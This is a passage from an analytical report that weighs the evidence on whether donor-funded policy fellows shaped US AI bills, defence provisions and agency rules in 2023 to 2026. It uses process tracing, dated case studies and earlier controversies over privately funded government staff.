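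Comparing offices whose fellows arrived in different years partly addresses the problem that offices more interested in AI seek out AI fellows. If letters jump in 2023 at offices whose fellows arrived that year, and in 2025 at offices whose fellows arrived then, general excitement about ChatGPT cannot easily explain both jumps. A member's new committee seat could still explain a jump at that member's office.

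The sample is also small, since Horizon had reached only 15 host offices by late 2025. If a typical office sends three AI letters a year and the number varies by chance alone, comparing those offices with 15 others gives a margin of error of about 1.75 letters a year on the estimated effect. The study could then detect an increase of more than half in an office's output, but would probably miss a smaller change. The problem is worse for bills, which are rarer than letters. Pooling Horizon's placements with TechCongress's would help, but it would mix fellows whose funders have different priorities.

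Letter counts also do not show what any letter achieved. They are better for testing whether fellows make offices busier on AI, or shift them from one AI topic to another, than for testing whether a particular fellow changed a particular law.

### Process tracing

For a single bill, the most promising method is process tracing, which means testing a causal claim by checking whether each step it implies left evidence. For example, the claim that a fellow got a 72-hour reporting deadline into a senator's bill is false if the deadline appeared in a draft before the fellow started work. If it appeared later, the claim could be true, but the deadline could also have come from someone else.

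Evidence of the fellow's influence would be nearly decisive if the fellow had emailed a proposal of 72 hours to a supervisor who had planned on 30 days, and 72 hours first appeared in a draft from Legislative Counsel the next morning.

Some rough numbers show how much the clues differ in strength. If a researcher starts by giving the claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, finding the timing clue raises that to only 29 per cent. The clue is certain to be there if the claim is true, but has perhaps a 60 per cent chance of being there if it is false, since the fellow may just have been in the office. The email might reach the researcher 20 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false. Finding it raises the probability from 20 to 83 per cent, while failing to find it lowers the probability only to 17 per cent. Because Congress keeps its emails private,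 the absence of such evidence about fellows is weak evidence that they did nothing.

In practice, most evidence comes from people's accounts, and here too programmes have reason to exaggerate a fellow's part and host offices have reason to play it down. Accounts are most credible when they go against the speaker's interest, as when a senator's chief of staff credits a fellow with an idea or a fellow says that an idea came from a lobbyist. Interviewing people separately and checking their memories against anything they wrote at the time also helps.

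A former fellow's account of work on an older law illustrates what public evidence can show about staff influence. *How My Congressional Fellowship Informed My Research Agenda* (Tama 2025) describes Tama's work for Representative Jim McGovern from January to August 2012 under an American Political Science Association fellowship. Tama's main task became the Magnitsky Act, which imposed sanctions on Russian officials who had committed gross human rights violations. McGovern had introduced versions of the bill in 2010 and 2011, before the fellowship began, so Tama could not have originated it.

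In an article for an association that was using it to advertise the fellowship, Tama claims only "a small role" in moving the bill forward, and that modesty makes the claim easier to believe. The office sent letters inviting other members to co-sponsor, and by August the bill had 39 co-sponsors from each party. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in June, under a Republican chair who had often clashed with McGovern. The House passed it by 365 votes to 43 in November, after Tama had left. Comparing texts would have shown nothing of Tama's in the law, even though winning support for a bill can matter more than improving its wording.

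Members had reasons besides the letters to support the bill. Russia had cracked down on protesters after its December 2011 elections and was arming the Syrian government, and Tama says both parties were growing more worried about Russia. Congress publishes the date each co-sponsor signs, so a researcher could check whether House members signed in clusters just after each letter went out. The Senate had a companion bill, whose supporters were reading the same news from Russia but had not received McGovern's letters. If the House bill gained co-sponsors in clusters after the letters and the Senate bill did not, the letters probably contributed.

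## Which bills and reports carry signs of fellows' work

Process tracing needs a specific text, and the natural candidates are the best-known AI bills and reports from 2023 to 2026 that came from offices with a fellow. Critics have pointed to these, and most have dates that outsiders can check. A fellow's contribution to each text gets one of three grades. It is documented if a written record or someone who was there identifies what the fellow did. It is plausible if a fellow who probably handled the subject was in the right office before the text was final. It is unsupported if only the placement links the fellow to the text, or if the dates or another source explain the text better.

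### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. Chipmakers need a federal licence to sell advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. The bill would have required licence applicants to certify that American customers had priority in buying those chips, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

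The Washington Examiner found that Banks hosted a Horizon fellow. During the placement, his office drafted letters with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China and its alleged part in exploiting gaps in the export rules. The bill, which addresses the same problem, came after the letters. The Examiner did not report when the fellow arrived or left, or whether the fellow worked on chips.

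Banks was interested in AI and China before Horizon placed its first fellows. Two years earlier, when he was in the House, he co-chaired an Armed Services Committee task force whose 2020 report urged the country to pursue AI on the model of the Manhattan Project. But giving American buyers priority for chips is a much narrower idea, and a senator could hold the broad view for years without thinking of it.

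Several others could have supplied the narrow idea. Warren's office had worked on the letters, and Warren became an original cosponsor. Microsoft and Amazon, both large buyers of Nvidia's chips, backed the bill because it would have put them ahead of Chinese rivals in the queue, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) noted that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also supported it. Their support doesn't show that they helped draft the bill, but each of these groups had the motive and the expertise to offer text.

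Banks got the measure into the defence bill before he introduced it separately. By September 2025 Roger Wicker, the chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had included it in the manager's amendment, the chair's package of floor changes to the bill. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to take it out. They kept it, and the Senate passed the defence bill by 77 votes to 20 in October (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Banks introduced the separate bill on 6 November with Warren, the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick, and the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons.

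The House defence bill had no such provision. Nvidia lobbied hard against the measure, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was outside the House Speaker's office on 3 December. Negotiators left GAIN AI out of the final law.

The idea may have survived in the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on exports of the H200, an Nvidia chip. Banks said the department had adopted GAIN AI's core principles, and his office repeated the claim in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Banks sponsored GAIN AI, which had just failed, so he has good reason to see its influence in the rule. If he is right, the proposal changed what officials do without becoming law, which is the most likely way for a fellow's work to affect policy.

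Banks' office did not answer the Examiner's question about the fellow's role. The fellow's placement overlapped with the letters, so a contribution to GAIN AI is plausible but unproven. Banks, Warren and two of the world's largest technology companies all had their own reasons to want the bill.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and its successors

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a short outline for an AI law. They led the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology. They proposed an independent body to license companies that develop powerful general-purpose models, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. They also proposed letting people sue over harm from AI, controlling exports of advanced models and chips, and requiring developers to disclose more about their systems.

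Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI and probably arrived that summer. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner identified Hawley as a host, and he is not on TechCongress' lists for 2025 and 2026.

Before 2023, Blumenthal had a strong record on technology but a thinner one on AI. He had co-written a bill on children's online safety and, in 2021, joined Senator Ed Markey in asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how Tesla advertised its driver-assistance software. In May 2023, he played an AI clone of his own voice to open the hearing at which Sam Altman testified.

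Most of the outline draws on proposals made before the fellow probably arrived. At the May hearing, Altman recommended licensing, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, said AI needed something like the process for approving drugs. Microsoft published its own call for licensing nine days later. In June Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post, and they included the idea in the outline. A newcomer from OpenAI was therefore best placed to help with the details, such as which models would need a licence.

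Blumenthal's office declined to tell Politico what the fellow had done, and the outline never became a bill. The two senators kept working together but moved away from licensing in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Their GUARD Act would require chatbot companies to check users' ages. Hawley also joined Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on a bill to make AI developers liable for harm. Steptoe's February 2026 list of enacted AI laws included none of these bills.

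The claim that a fellow brought licensing to Blumenthal is unsupported, but some influence on the details is plausible. The later bills are mixed evidence of steering. The testing bill addresses the dangers Open Philanthropy worries about, but the chatbot bill addresses harm to children now.

### The Senate roadmap

On 15 May 2024 Schumer and his three leads on AI, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, published a 31-page roadmap for AI policy. They had held nine closed forums with more than 150 participants. They asked Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and left regulation largely to the committees. They also asked committees to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and to assess its likelihood and dangers.

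All three of Schumer's leads had Horizon fellows by October 2023. Few groups of fellows could have been better placed, and if fellows steered policy anywhere in Congress, signs of it should appear in this document.

Three of the four senators had worked on AI for years. Young co-sponsored an AI bill in 2017. Heinrich, a founder of the Senate's AI caucus, sponsored a bill for a national AI strategy in 2019. Schumer and Young wrote the research bill that became the core of the CHIPS and Science Act. Rounds became a leader of the AI caucus in 2023 and had handled cyber and military technology on the Armed Services Committee.

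The largest request, for $32 billion a year, had also appeared earlier, in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. The senators also endorsed the CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers access to computing power through a national research resource. A federal task force, whose work Congress ordered in a 2020 law, set out the plan for that resource in January 2023. Heinrich's first fellow could have helped turn the plan into a bill, but could not have helped develop the plan itself.

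The passage on AGI is a better candidate for a sign of fellows' work, because few senators discussed AGI in 2023, while Open Philanthropy had funded work on its dangers for years. But some of the forums' guests raised the same dangers with senators in person, and one forum was about long-term risk, so senators could have included the subject without an aide's suggestion.

Heinrich's and Young's offices had played down their fellows' role when Politico asked, seven months before the roadmap came out. The roadmap was not a bill. In February 2026, Steptoe listed the House version of the CREATE AI Act as merely introduced. A fellow's influence on the AGI passage is plausible, but influence on the roadmap as a whole is unsupported, because its main proposals have older, well-known sources. If three well-placed fellows were trying to persuade Congress to license AI developers, the roadmap suggests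 that they failed.

### The House task force report

House leaders of both parties created a 24-member AI task force in February 2024, and its members made 89 recommendations in their report that December. They favoured letting existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors and adding rules step by step, and did not propose a licensing body.

The chair, Jay Obernolte, and the Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, needed a fellow less than most members of Congress did. Obernolte, a California Republican, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence and had run a video-game company before entering Congress. Lieu had studied computer science. In January 2023 he introduced a resolution on AI written by ChatGPT, and that June he proposed a national commission on AI.

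The Washington Examiner's account of Horizon's hosts does not mention the task force. Any of the 24 members, or the committees whose staff contributed, could have had a fellow during 2024, but a fellow's name among the report's staff credits shows only that the person was there. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who sat on the task force, hosted a TechCongress fellow, but TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* places that fellow in her office more than a year after the report came out.

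It is hard to find a participant's account that credits a fellow with any of the 89 recommendations. The recommendations had no legal force, and the claim that a fellow influenced them is unsupported.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

After GAIN AI failed and the Commerce Department loosened its controls on the H200, Banks tried again with the AI OVERWATCH Act. He introduced it on 30 April 2026 with Warren, Cotton and three other senators, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The bill would ban sales of the most capable chips to China and other adversaries. For less advanced AI chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that a sale would not reduce American supply, and tell Congress 30 days before approving it. GAIN AI would have required a similar certification from the companies themselves.

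More fellows worked in offices connected to this bill than to GAIN AI, though mostly in the House. Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had already introduced a version there. His committee's majority staff included a TechCongress fellow who worked on export controls during 2025. By that December, the committee had hired the fellow permanently to cover export controls on emerging technology, according to TechCongress. Another TechCongress fellow interested in export controls arrived in January 2026. Horizon has also placed a fellow with the committee, and its profile describes her work as "supporting export controls". John Moolenaar, whose House committee on competition with China backed the bill, had a fellow covering AI, semiconductors and export controls in 2025.

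The former fellow on the Foreign Affairs Committee's staff very probably worked on the House version, since export controls on new technology had become that person's job. This is the strongest position any fellow in these cases held, but the counterfactual effect may be small. The committee has authority over export controls and always needs someone to handle them, so without the former fellow it would have hired someone else, perhaps with less technical knowledge.

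The members' records point the same way. Mast and Moolenaar were already campaigning for tighter controls on China, and Banks and Warren had been doing so together since 2025. The bill was also a direct reply to the administration's new export policy, as Lawfare explains, so that policy accounts for its timing. Americans for Responsible Innovation again supported the bill. None of the sponsors has publicly credited a fellow.

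In July the Senate added the bill to its defence bill for fiscal 2027. The last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach it to the final version, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 5 December it was not yet law. It is plausible that a fellow contributed to the House version. The evidence for a contribution to the Senate version is weaker, because no fellow is known to have been in Banks' office in 2026.

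### What the fellows say, and fellows with other subjects

Fellows' own accounts describe the kind of work they do more than particular bills. Charlie Mlcek joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee as a Horizon fellow in 2025, straight from university. In an interview with Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*, Mlcek expected to "pitch members on ideas for potential legislation, letters or hearings". Horizon's description of the fellowship implies less initiative, but Mlcek's expectation fits what Shorr heard in TechCongress' host offices. Mlcek had volunteered for the 2024 Trump campaign and said the goal was to promote American AI innovation and national security. This does not easily fit some critics' picture of fellows bringing a funder's fear of catastrophe into Congress. The interview dates from the start of the fellowship, so it shows only what Mlcek hoped to do.

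Some fellows did not work on AI legislation, so their placements are not evidence about AI bills. In 2025 the TechCongress fellow with Representative Kevin Mullin worked on the electricity grid and telecommunications, and the one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam worked on modernising the government's computer systems. TechCongress named AI among the duties of eight of that year's 14 fellows.

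It is easy to mistake a fellow's presence in a congressional office for influence on its bills. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from regulating AI for three years. Trahan had a TechCongress fellow at the time, a software developer interested in data privacy, scams and competition, but nothing public connects the fellow to the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, so it is unlikely that safety-aligned funders steered it.

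### How many provisions became law

Most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 has passed inside the annual defence bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). ETO, a project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted 37 sections related to AI in the fiscal 2026 defence law, enacted on 18 December 2025. In February 2026, Steptoe was following more than 50 AI bills outside the defence bill and listed only one as law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

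None of these provisions has a documented contribution from a fellow. The same is true of the best-known bills, none of which had become law by 5 December 2026. The clearest documented contribution to an AI bill is still Allison Jia's work on the definitions in a Senate bill that was not enacted before its Congress ended.

The count of zero covers only what people have put on the record. Most of the 37 sections have no obvious single author, and Congress keeps its drafts private, so outsiders can't count the provisions that fellows worked on. They can check whether a provision's sponsor had a fellow on the subject and whether the dates fit.

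| Enacted measure | Nearest known fellow | What the dates show | Fellow's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | TechCongress fellow on AI with Amy Klobuchar, a lead sponsor, from January 2025 | Sponsors first introduced the bill in June 2024 | Unsupported |
| Section 1535, a Pentagon committee on future AI | TechCongress fellow on AI with Rounds, from January 2025 | Rounds introduced a similar bill in July 2025 | Plausible |
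| Section 1532, a Pentagon ban on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek | TechCongress fellow on AI with Moolenaar's committee, from January 2025 | Moolenaar introduced a broader ban in June 2025 | Plausible but weak |
| Limits on American investment in Chinese technology | None known | President Biden ordered similar limits in 2023 | Unsupported |

Section 1535 is the most interesting of these because its subject is close to the safety-aligned funders' main concern. It creates a steering committee of senior defence officials to forecast how AI will develop, study the threats and plan for advanced systems, including AGI. Rounds' bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. ETO's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) shows that the enacted section keeps this deadline but calls the committee the Artificial Intelligence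 Futures Steering Committee. The link between Rounds' bill and the law is therefore fairly clear.

No direct evidence connects the fellow to Rounds' bill. The fellow covered AI and science policy and had been in the office for about six months. But Rounds had already signed the roadmap, which asked for much the same study of AGI, and he chaired the Armed Services subcommittee that handles cyber and AI. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China had gone much further, calling for a government programme to build AGI first. Rounds may have wanted the committee to help win a race with China rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

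The DeepSeek ban has even more possible sources. In January 2025 the Navy told its personnel not to use the company's models, and several members of Congress introduced bans that spring and summer.

### How the choice of cases distorts the picture

Starting with a fellow and then looking for a bill, as in every case above, makes fellows seem more influential than they are. AI became a popular subject in Congress, so a fellow who did nothing could still be placed in an office that produced an AI bill.

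Steptoe's tracker gives some idea of how common that is. It lists AI bills led or co-led by at least 28 senators. The press investigations and TechCongress' 2025 and 2026 lists identify 12 senators who have hosted a fellow since 2023. At least eight of these 12 known hosts (about two-thirds) led or co-led an AI bill on the tracker, compared with at least 20 of the other 88 senators (just under a quarter).

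The fellows' effect is probably smaller than it looks, because several of these senators were already working on AI and probably took fellows for that reason. Mark Warner joined Hawley in a bill on layoffs caused by AI in November 2025, two months before his TechCongress fellow started. Ron Wyden first introduced his bill on automated decisions in 2019, and his current fellow arrived in 2026. Klobuchar had introduced her bills on deceptive election material and on pricing algorithms before her 2025 fellow came. Another 20 senators led bills without a known fellow, which suggests that a personal office can manage without one, although some of them may have had fellows whom no list mentions.

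The bills also differ in their aims. Cynthia Lummis, who had a TechCongress fellow on AI and competition in 2025, proposed to protect AI developers from lawsuits if they met certain conditions. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to make it easier to sue them. Someone who started with bills the funders would like, and then looked for a fellow, would find Blumenthal and miss Lummis.

Fellows' work can also go undetected, as when a fellow persuades a senator to drop a bad clause or talks another office out of a bill. Section 1535 may be an example. An earlier version of the defence bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Somebody removed the definition before the law passed, which left the Pentagon free to decide what its committee is supposed to plan for. That deletion may matter more than anything in Rounds' original bill. The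 person who made it could have been a lawyer tidying the text, a Pentagon official who disliked the definition or a fellow who thought it was wrong.

Former fellows also drop out of the count when an office hires them. The export-control specialist at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, a former fellow, now appears on the payroll like any other aide, so anything that person writes will look like the work of ordinary committee staff.

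## What funded staff did in federal agencies

In a federal agency, a few officials can write a rule, a guidance memo or a test for an AI model, and one political appointee can approve it. Fellows may therefore be most likely to have changed AI policy in agencies, although reporters have covered agencies much less than Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that restricts sales of sensitive technology abroad, has only several hundred employees, and few of them follow any one technology. Analysts and engineers draft an export rule, lawyers check it, and other departments and the White House comment. Congress has exempted these rules from the usual requirement to publish a draft and answer public comments first. The only person involved who understands AI chips or laboratory machines can therefore have a large say in which ones the rule covers, and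 companies may not see the definition until it is binding.

Outside specialists can also hold more authority in an agency than a fellow has in Congress. The Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignments at the departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration. All four had brought in scientists and professors to lead technical projects, and the rules let people on IPA assignments supervise federal employees. These people made up less than 1 per cent of each agency's civilian staff, but that share understates their influence because project leaders have more influence than the average employee.

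Agencies also leave more records that outsiders can obtain. Every IPA assignment requires a written agreement, and GAO auditors reviewed 53 of them for the assignment's purpose, duties and expected results. Anyone can request these agreements under the Freedom of Information Act. Drafts are harder to get because agencies may withhold records of internal deliberations for 25 years. The Act covers the White House budget and science offices but not the president's closest advisers or the National Security Council's staff.

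The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, refused to release its records or open its meetings until a privacy group sued and a court ordered it to do both. The group then obtained slides that outside organisations had shown the commission, according to its lawyer Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*. But the government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure.

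### Which staff count

Some agency staff with a background in AI safety are current fellows. Others are former fellows who took ordinary government jobs, which they might not have found without the fellowship. Both groups are relevant to what the fellowships changed. Critics of the safety-aligned funders tend to treat everyone in an agency with this background as part of one network.

Specialists whom agencies hired directly from safety organisations do not count as philanthropically funded staff. The best-known example is Paul Christiano, whom the Commerce Department named head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute in April 2024. The department had set up the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models. Christiano had led a research team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make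 AI systems do what people intend. He needed no fellowship to get the job. Hires like his are relevant to a separate question, how much donors influence government by funding research, because safety-aligned funders support many of the organisations these specialists come from.

It is not always clear who counts as philanthropically funded agency staff. Ben Buchanan, for example, worked in the White House on Georgetown's payroll but at the government's expense. Horizon's alumni can also be hard to classify. Horizon names three employers in its July 2026 call: the State Department, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The commission is a temporary body that advises Congress, so working there is public service but not agency work. One of the commission's policy advisers, Zeena Nisar, had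 earlier supported work on export controls as a technology fellow with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to Georgetown University's *Zeena Nisar*.

### Hosts and known tasks

Horizon's recruitment calls and the press name many agency hosts but seldom describe what a fellow did there.

| Host | Fellow's programme | Known task | Known to have stayed in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Horizon | Research on export controls and combined AI and biological risks | Received an offer |
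| Department of Health and Human Services | Horizon | Helped run the free COVID test and mask programme | No |
| Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | Horizon | None | No |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Horizon | None | No |
| Defense Department | Horizon | None | Alumni work there, but not necessarily in the office that hosted them |
| State Department | Horizon | None | Alumni work there, but not necessarily in the office that hosted them |
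| White House | Horizon | None | No |
| White House Office of Management and Budget | Stanford | Drafted guidance on agencies' use of AI and part of an executive order | No |

The fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security was a data scientist. The Washington Examiner quoted Horizon's profile of the fellow, which described research on "export controls and their ability to mitigate converged AI and bio risks". The risk is that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The fellow later received an offer to continue in government, but the newspaper did not report whether they accepted.

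In January 2025 the bureau restricted exports of some advanced laboratory instruments, partly because they produce data that could train AI models for biology. The fellow's research was on a closely related subject, so it is plausible that the fellow contributed to the restrictions. Confirming this would require the dates of the placement and a memo or draft linking the fellow to the restrictions.

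A funder's choice of subject probably matters most in an office this small. If nobody else at the bureau was studying how AI and biological risks combine, just supplying an expert would have made the bureau more likely to act on them.

The bureau would have heard similar arguments without a fellow, though. In October 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", the Examiner reported. Politico found that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. Matheny had reason to make RAND's work sound important to his staff. But if he was even partly right, RAND work funded by the same donor was also reaching these officials, which makes the fellow's separate effect smaller.

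The clearest account of this work concerns Avi Gupta, a Stanford student rather than a Horizon fellow. Gupta spent the summer of 2023 at the White House budget office, according to Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023), helping to write guidance on how federal agencies should manage the risks of the AI they use. Gupta spoke to nearly every major agency about it. Then ChatGPT and its rivals made AI a priority for the administration, and Gupta "ended up playing a role" in drafting President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023 because Gupta's team was small and knew the subject.

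That is Gupta's own account, in an article that invited applications for the next class, and it does not identify any sentence that Gupta wrote. It is still credible, because Gupta claims only "a role" and attributes the opportunity to being "in the right place at the right time". Both documents would have existed without Gupta, because laws from 2020 and 2022 already required the budget office to issue guidance on AI, and the president wanted an order. Gupta may have made them better or quicker to write.

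The Energy Department's emerging technology office could probably have replaced a Horizon fellow, because it had two other sources of technical staff. PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* lists the office among past hosts. The department also ran its own fellowship there for postgraduates and academics, which Zintellect's *Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies Fellow* advertised. Diya TV reported that the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a government programme, placed 11 AI specialists in eight agencies, including one in this office who was to work on AI tools that speed up permits for energy projects.

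The blank entries for the Defense and State departments are weak evidence of how useful fellows were there. Much of the work is sensitive and some is classified, so a fellow who changed a policy might not be free to mention it.

### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Most of the questions critics now ask about Horizon came up in an earlier dispute over donor-funded staff. In March 2022, before Horizon had placed anyone, Politico reported that a charitable venture of Eric Schmidt's had indirectly paid at least two people at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Schmidt had invested in several AI companies, including Rebellion Defense, a military contractor.

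Schmidt Futures was a company, so it could not sponsor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignments itself. It gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that placed experts in government through its Day One Project. By December 2022 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, had found at least 24 of the federation's fellows in federal posts, including at the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy and Transportation, the budget office and the Federal Trade Commission (*Working the Refs*). Schmidt was a main donor to the fellowships but not the only one.

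Some of the objections came from inside the science office. Winters wrote that the office's lawyers urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. The office's general counsel, Rachel Wallace, later filed a whistleblower complaint over the possible conflicts of interest. Two other officials kept part-time jobs at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre whose board Schmidt chaired.

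Schmidt Futures answered that it was one of 20 contributors to a fund administered by a neutral party and had no control over appointments or policies (Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding*). A White House spokesperson also denied that Schmidt or the federation had any influence over policy, according to InfluenceWatch. The watchdog thought the claim to be one of 20 understated Schmidt Futures' role, because a published article credited Schmidt Futures with leading the effort to create the Day One Project, and the federation listed it first among its funders.

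The watchdog also noticed that the federation had removed one fellow, a Schmidt Futures employee, from its public list within days of Politico's story. This looks like concealment, but it could also be routine editing, since the federation later removed another fellow with no known connection to Schmidt.

In January 2023 Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to the office's director asking for the names, duties and agreements of everyone there on an IPA assignment (Grassley, 2023). The letter also repeated Politico's best documentary evidence, an internal email of August 2021 in which a White House official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Aidinoff joined as a fellow, became the office's acting chief of staff six weeks later and then gave up the fellowship.

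The government seems to have chosen Aidinoff first and then looked for someone to pay him. He had already worked for Biden, so the donor did not bring him to the administration's attention, and he soon held a senior post without the fellowship. The money may only have let him start six weeks early. A donor could still gain goodwill that way, and the email explains why some officials treated the federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. But neither the watchdog nor Grassley identified a decision that a Schmidt-funded official had changed to suit Schmidt's investments.

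Horizon recruits its fellows before any office has asked for them, so its funders have less say over who fills a particular post than Schmidt Futures might have had.

Neither the reports nor GAO's audit, published two months earlier, led to a proper count of such officials. GAO had recommended that the Office of Personnel Management collect complete data on IPA assignments, but the office disagreed, so Senator Ted Cruz was still asking agencies for names in 2024.

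### After the change of administration

President Trump took office in January 2025 and began to cut staff and reverse his predecessor's AI policies. These changes give a rough test of how much of the fellows' work lasted, but not of whether it had any effect, because a document can matter for two years and then disappear.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but his administration kept parts of the accompanying guidance on agencies' own use of AI. The budget office had issued that guidance in March 2024. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced it with a version that still required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, list their uses of AI and test systems before relying on them for high-stakes decisions. Some of what Gupta's team had worked on therefore remained in force, although nobody has said whether any of the surviving provisions came from Gupta.

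The new guidance keeps the requirement for human oversight of high-stakes AI, but agencies may not have the staff to carry it out. In October 2026, a technology official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

The offices that hosted funded staff fared differently. The Energy Department dismantled nine offices in late 2025 and created a combined office for AI and quantum computing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New DOE Re-Organization Raises Uncertainty for American Science, Energy Innovation, and Affordability*. The department therefore still had an office covering the emerging technology office's subject. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost about a third of its staff. The health department stopped taking orders for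 free COVID tests in March 2025, but an emergency programme would have ended under any president.

The Bureau of Industry and Security survived but changed its policy on chips. By July 2026 a think tank that favours strict controls was warning that even limited sales of high-end chips to Chinese buyers posed a serious risk (FDD's *Bureau of Industry and Security*). The Horizon fellow's work concerned biological risk, so the change on chips does not show that the bureau discarded it.

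Horizon also changed which past hosts it named in its calls for applicants. The 2025 call included the Energy Department's office and the cybersecurity agency. The July 2026 call, which Binghamton University reprinted, left both out and named the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Horizon probably chose the hosts most likely to attract applicants that year. The omissions are a small sign that the two agencies, which had been through cuts or reorganisation, had become less attractive to applicants or less able to take fellows.

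Demand for fellows continued. Brian O'Neil, a biosecurity graduate in Horizon's 2025 class, planned to start at a think tank that June and then move to the executive branch (Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World*). A year later Horizon opened its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people only to the executive branch. Horizon would probably not have created it if agencies had stopped accepting its fellows.

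The new fellowship also departs from Horizon's original idea, as it seems to favour quick help over long government careers. Its fellows earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and senior fellows at least $250,000 (Ogar 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). The government's main pay scale stops a little below $200,000, so an agency could not easily have hired the senior fellows itself, and they probably displace few ordinary hires. But at these rates some fellows will surely refuse a government salary afterwards, an outcome Remco Zwetsloot had set Horizon's pay to avoid.

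Fellows who had moved into ordinary federal jobs may have been more exposed to dismissal than those still on fellowships. In early 2025 the administration dismissed thousands of employees who were still on probation, which usually lasts a year or two after hiring. Someone who finished a fellowship in 2023 or 2024 and then joined an agency could easily have been among them. Horizon's retention figure would not show such dismissals, because the July 2026 call counts alumni who "have transitioned" to policy and government roles, which would include anyone who later lost that job.

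The administration was also recruiting technologists while making cuts. In February 2025 it abolished the Presidential Management Fellows, a long-standing route into federal jobs. But the U.S. Digital Corps, a government fellowship for early-career technologists, graduated its largest class in July 2026, and the head of the personnel office told the graduates that the government had "starved for talent" (Robles (2026), *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The shortage that Horizon says it exists to fill was real enough that officials of both parties complained about it. Government programmes were also supplying some of the same kind of people, which again raises the question of displacement.

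This shows very little about fellows in general. Only two of the Horizon placements in the table have a known task, and both are known because Horizon described them, one when a reporter asked Zwetsloot for highlights. They are probably among the more presentable placements, though the secrecy of defence work may hide better ones. Two cases are too few to give a survival rate. They also cannot show that the 2025 cuts fell on safety work in particular, since the administration also closed the entire US Agency for International Development, which regularly hosted AAAS fellows.

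Anyone could run a better test with public records. Each department should have an agreement or equivalent document for every Horizon fellow it has hosted. A reporter who requested them all would learn the dates and duties of each placement, which ones agencies renewed in 2025, and which they ended early.

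## What studies of congressional staff imply

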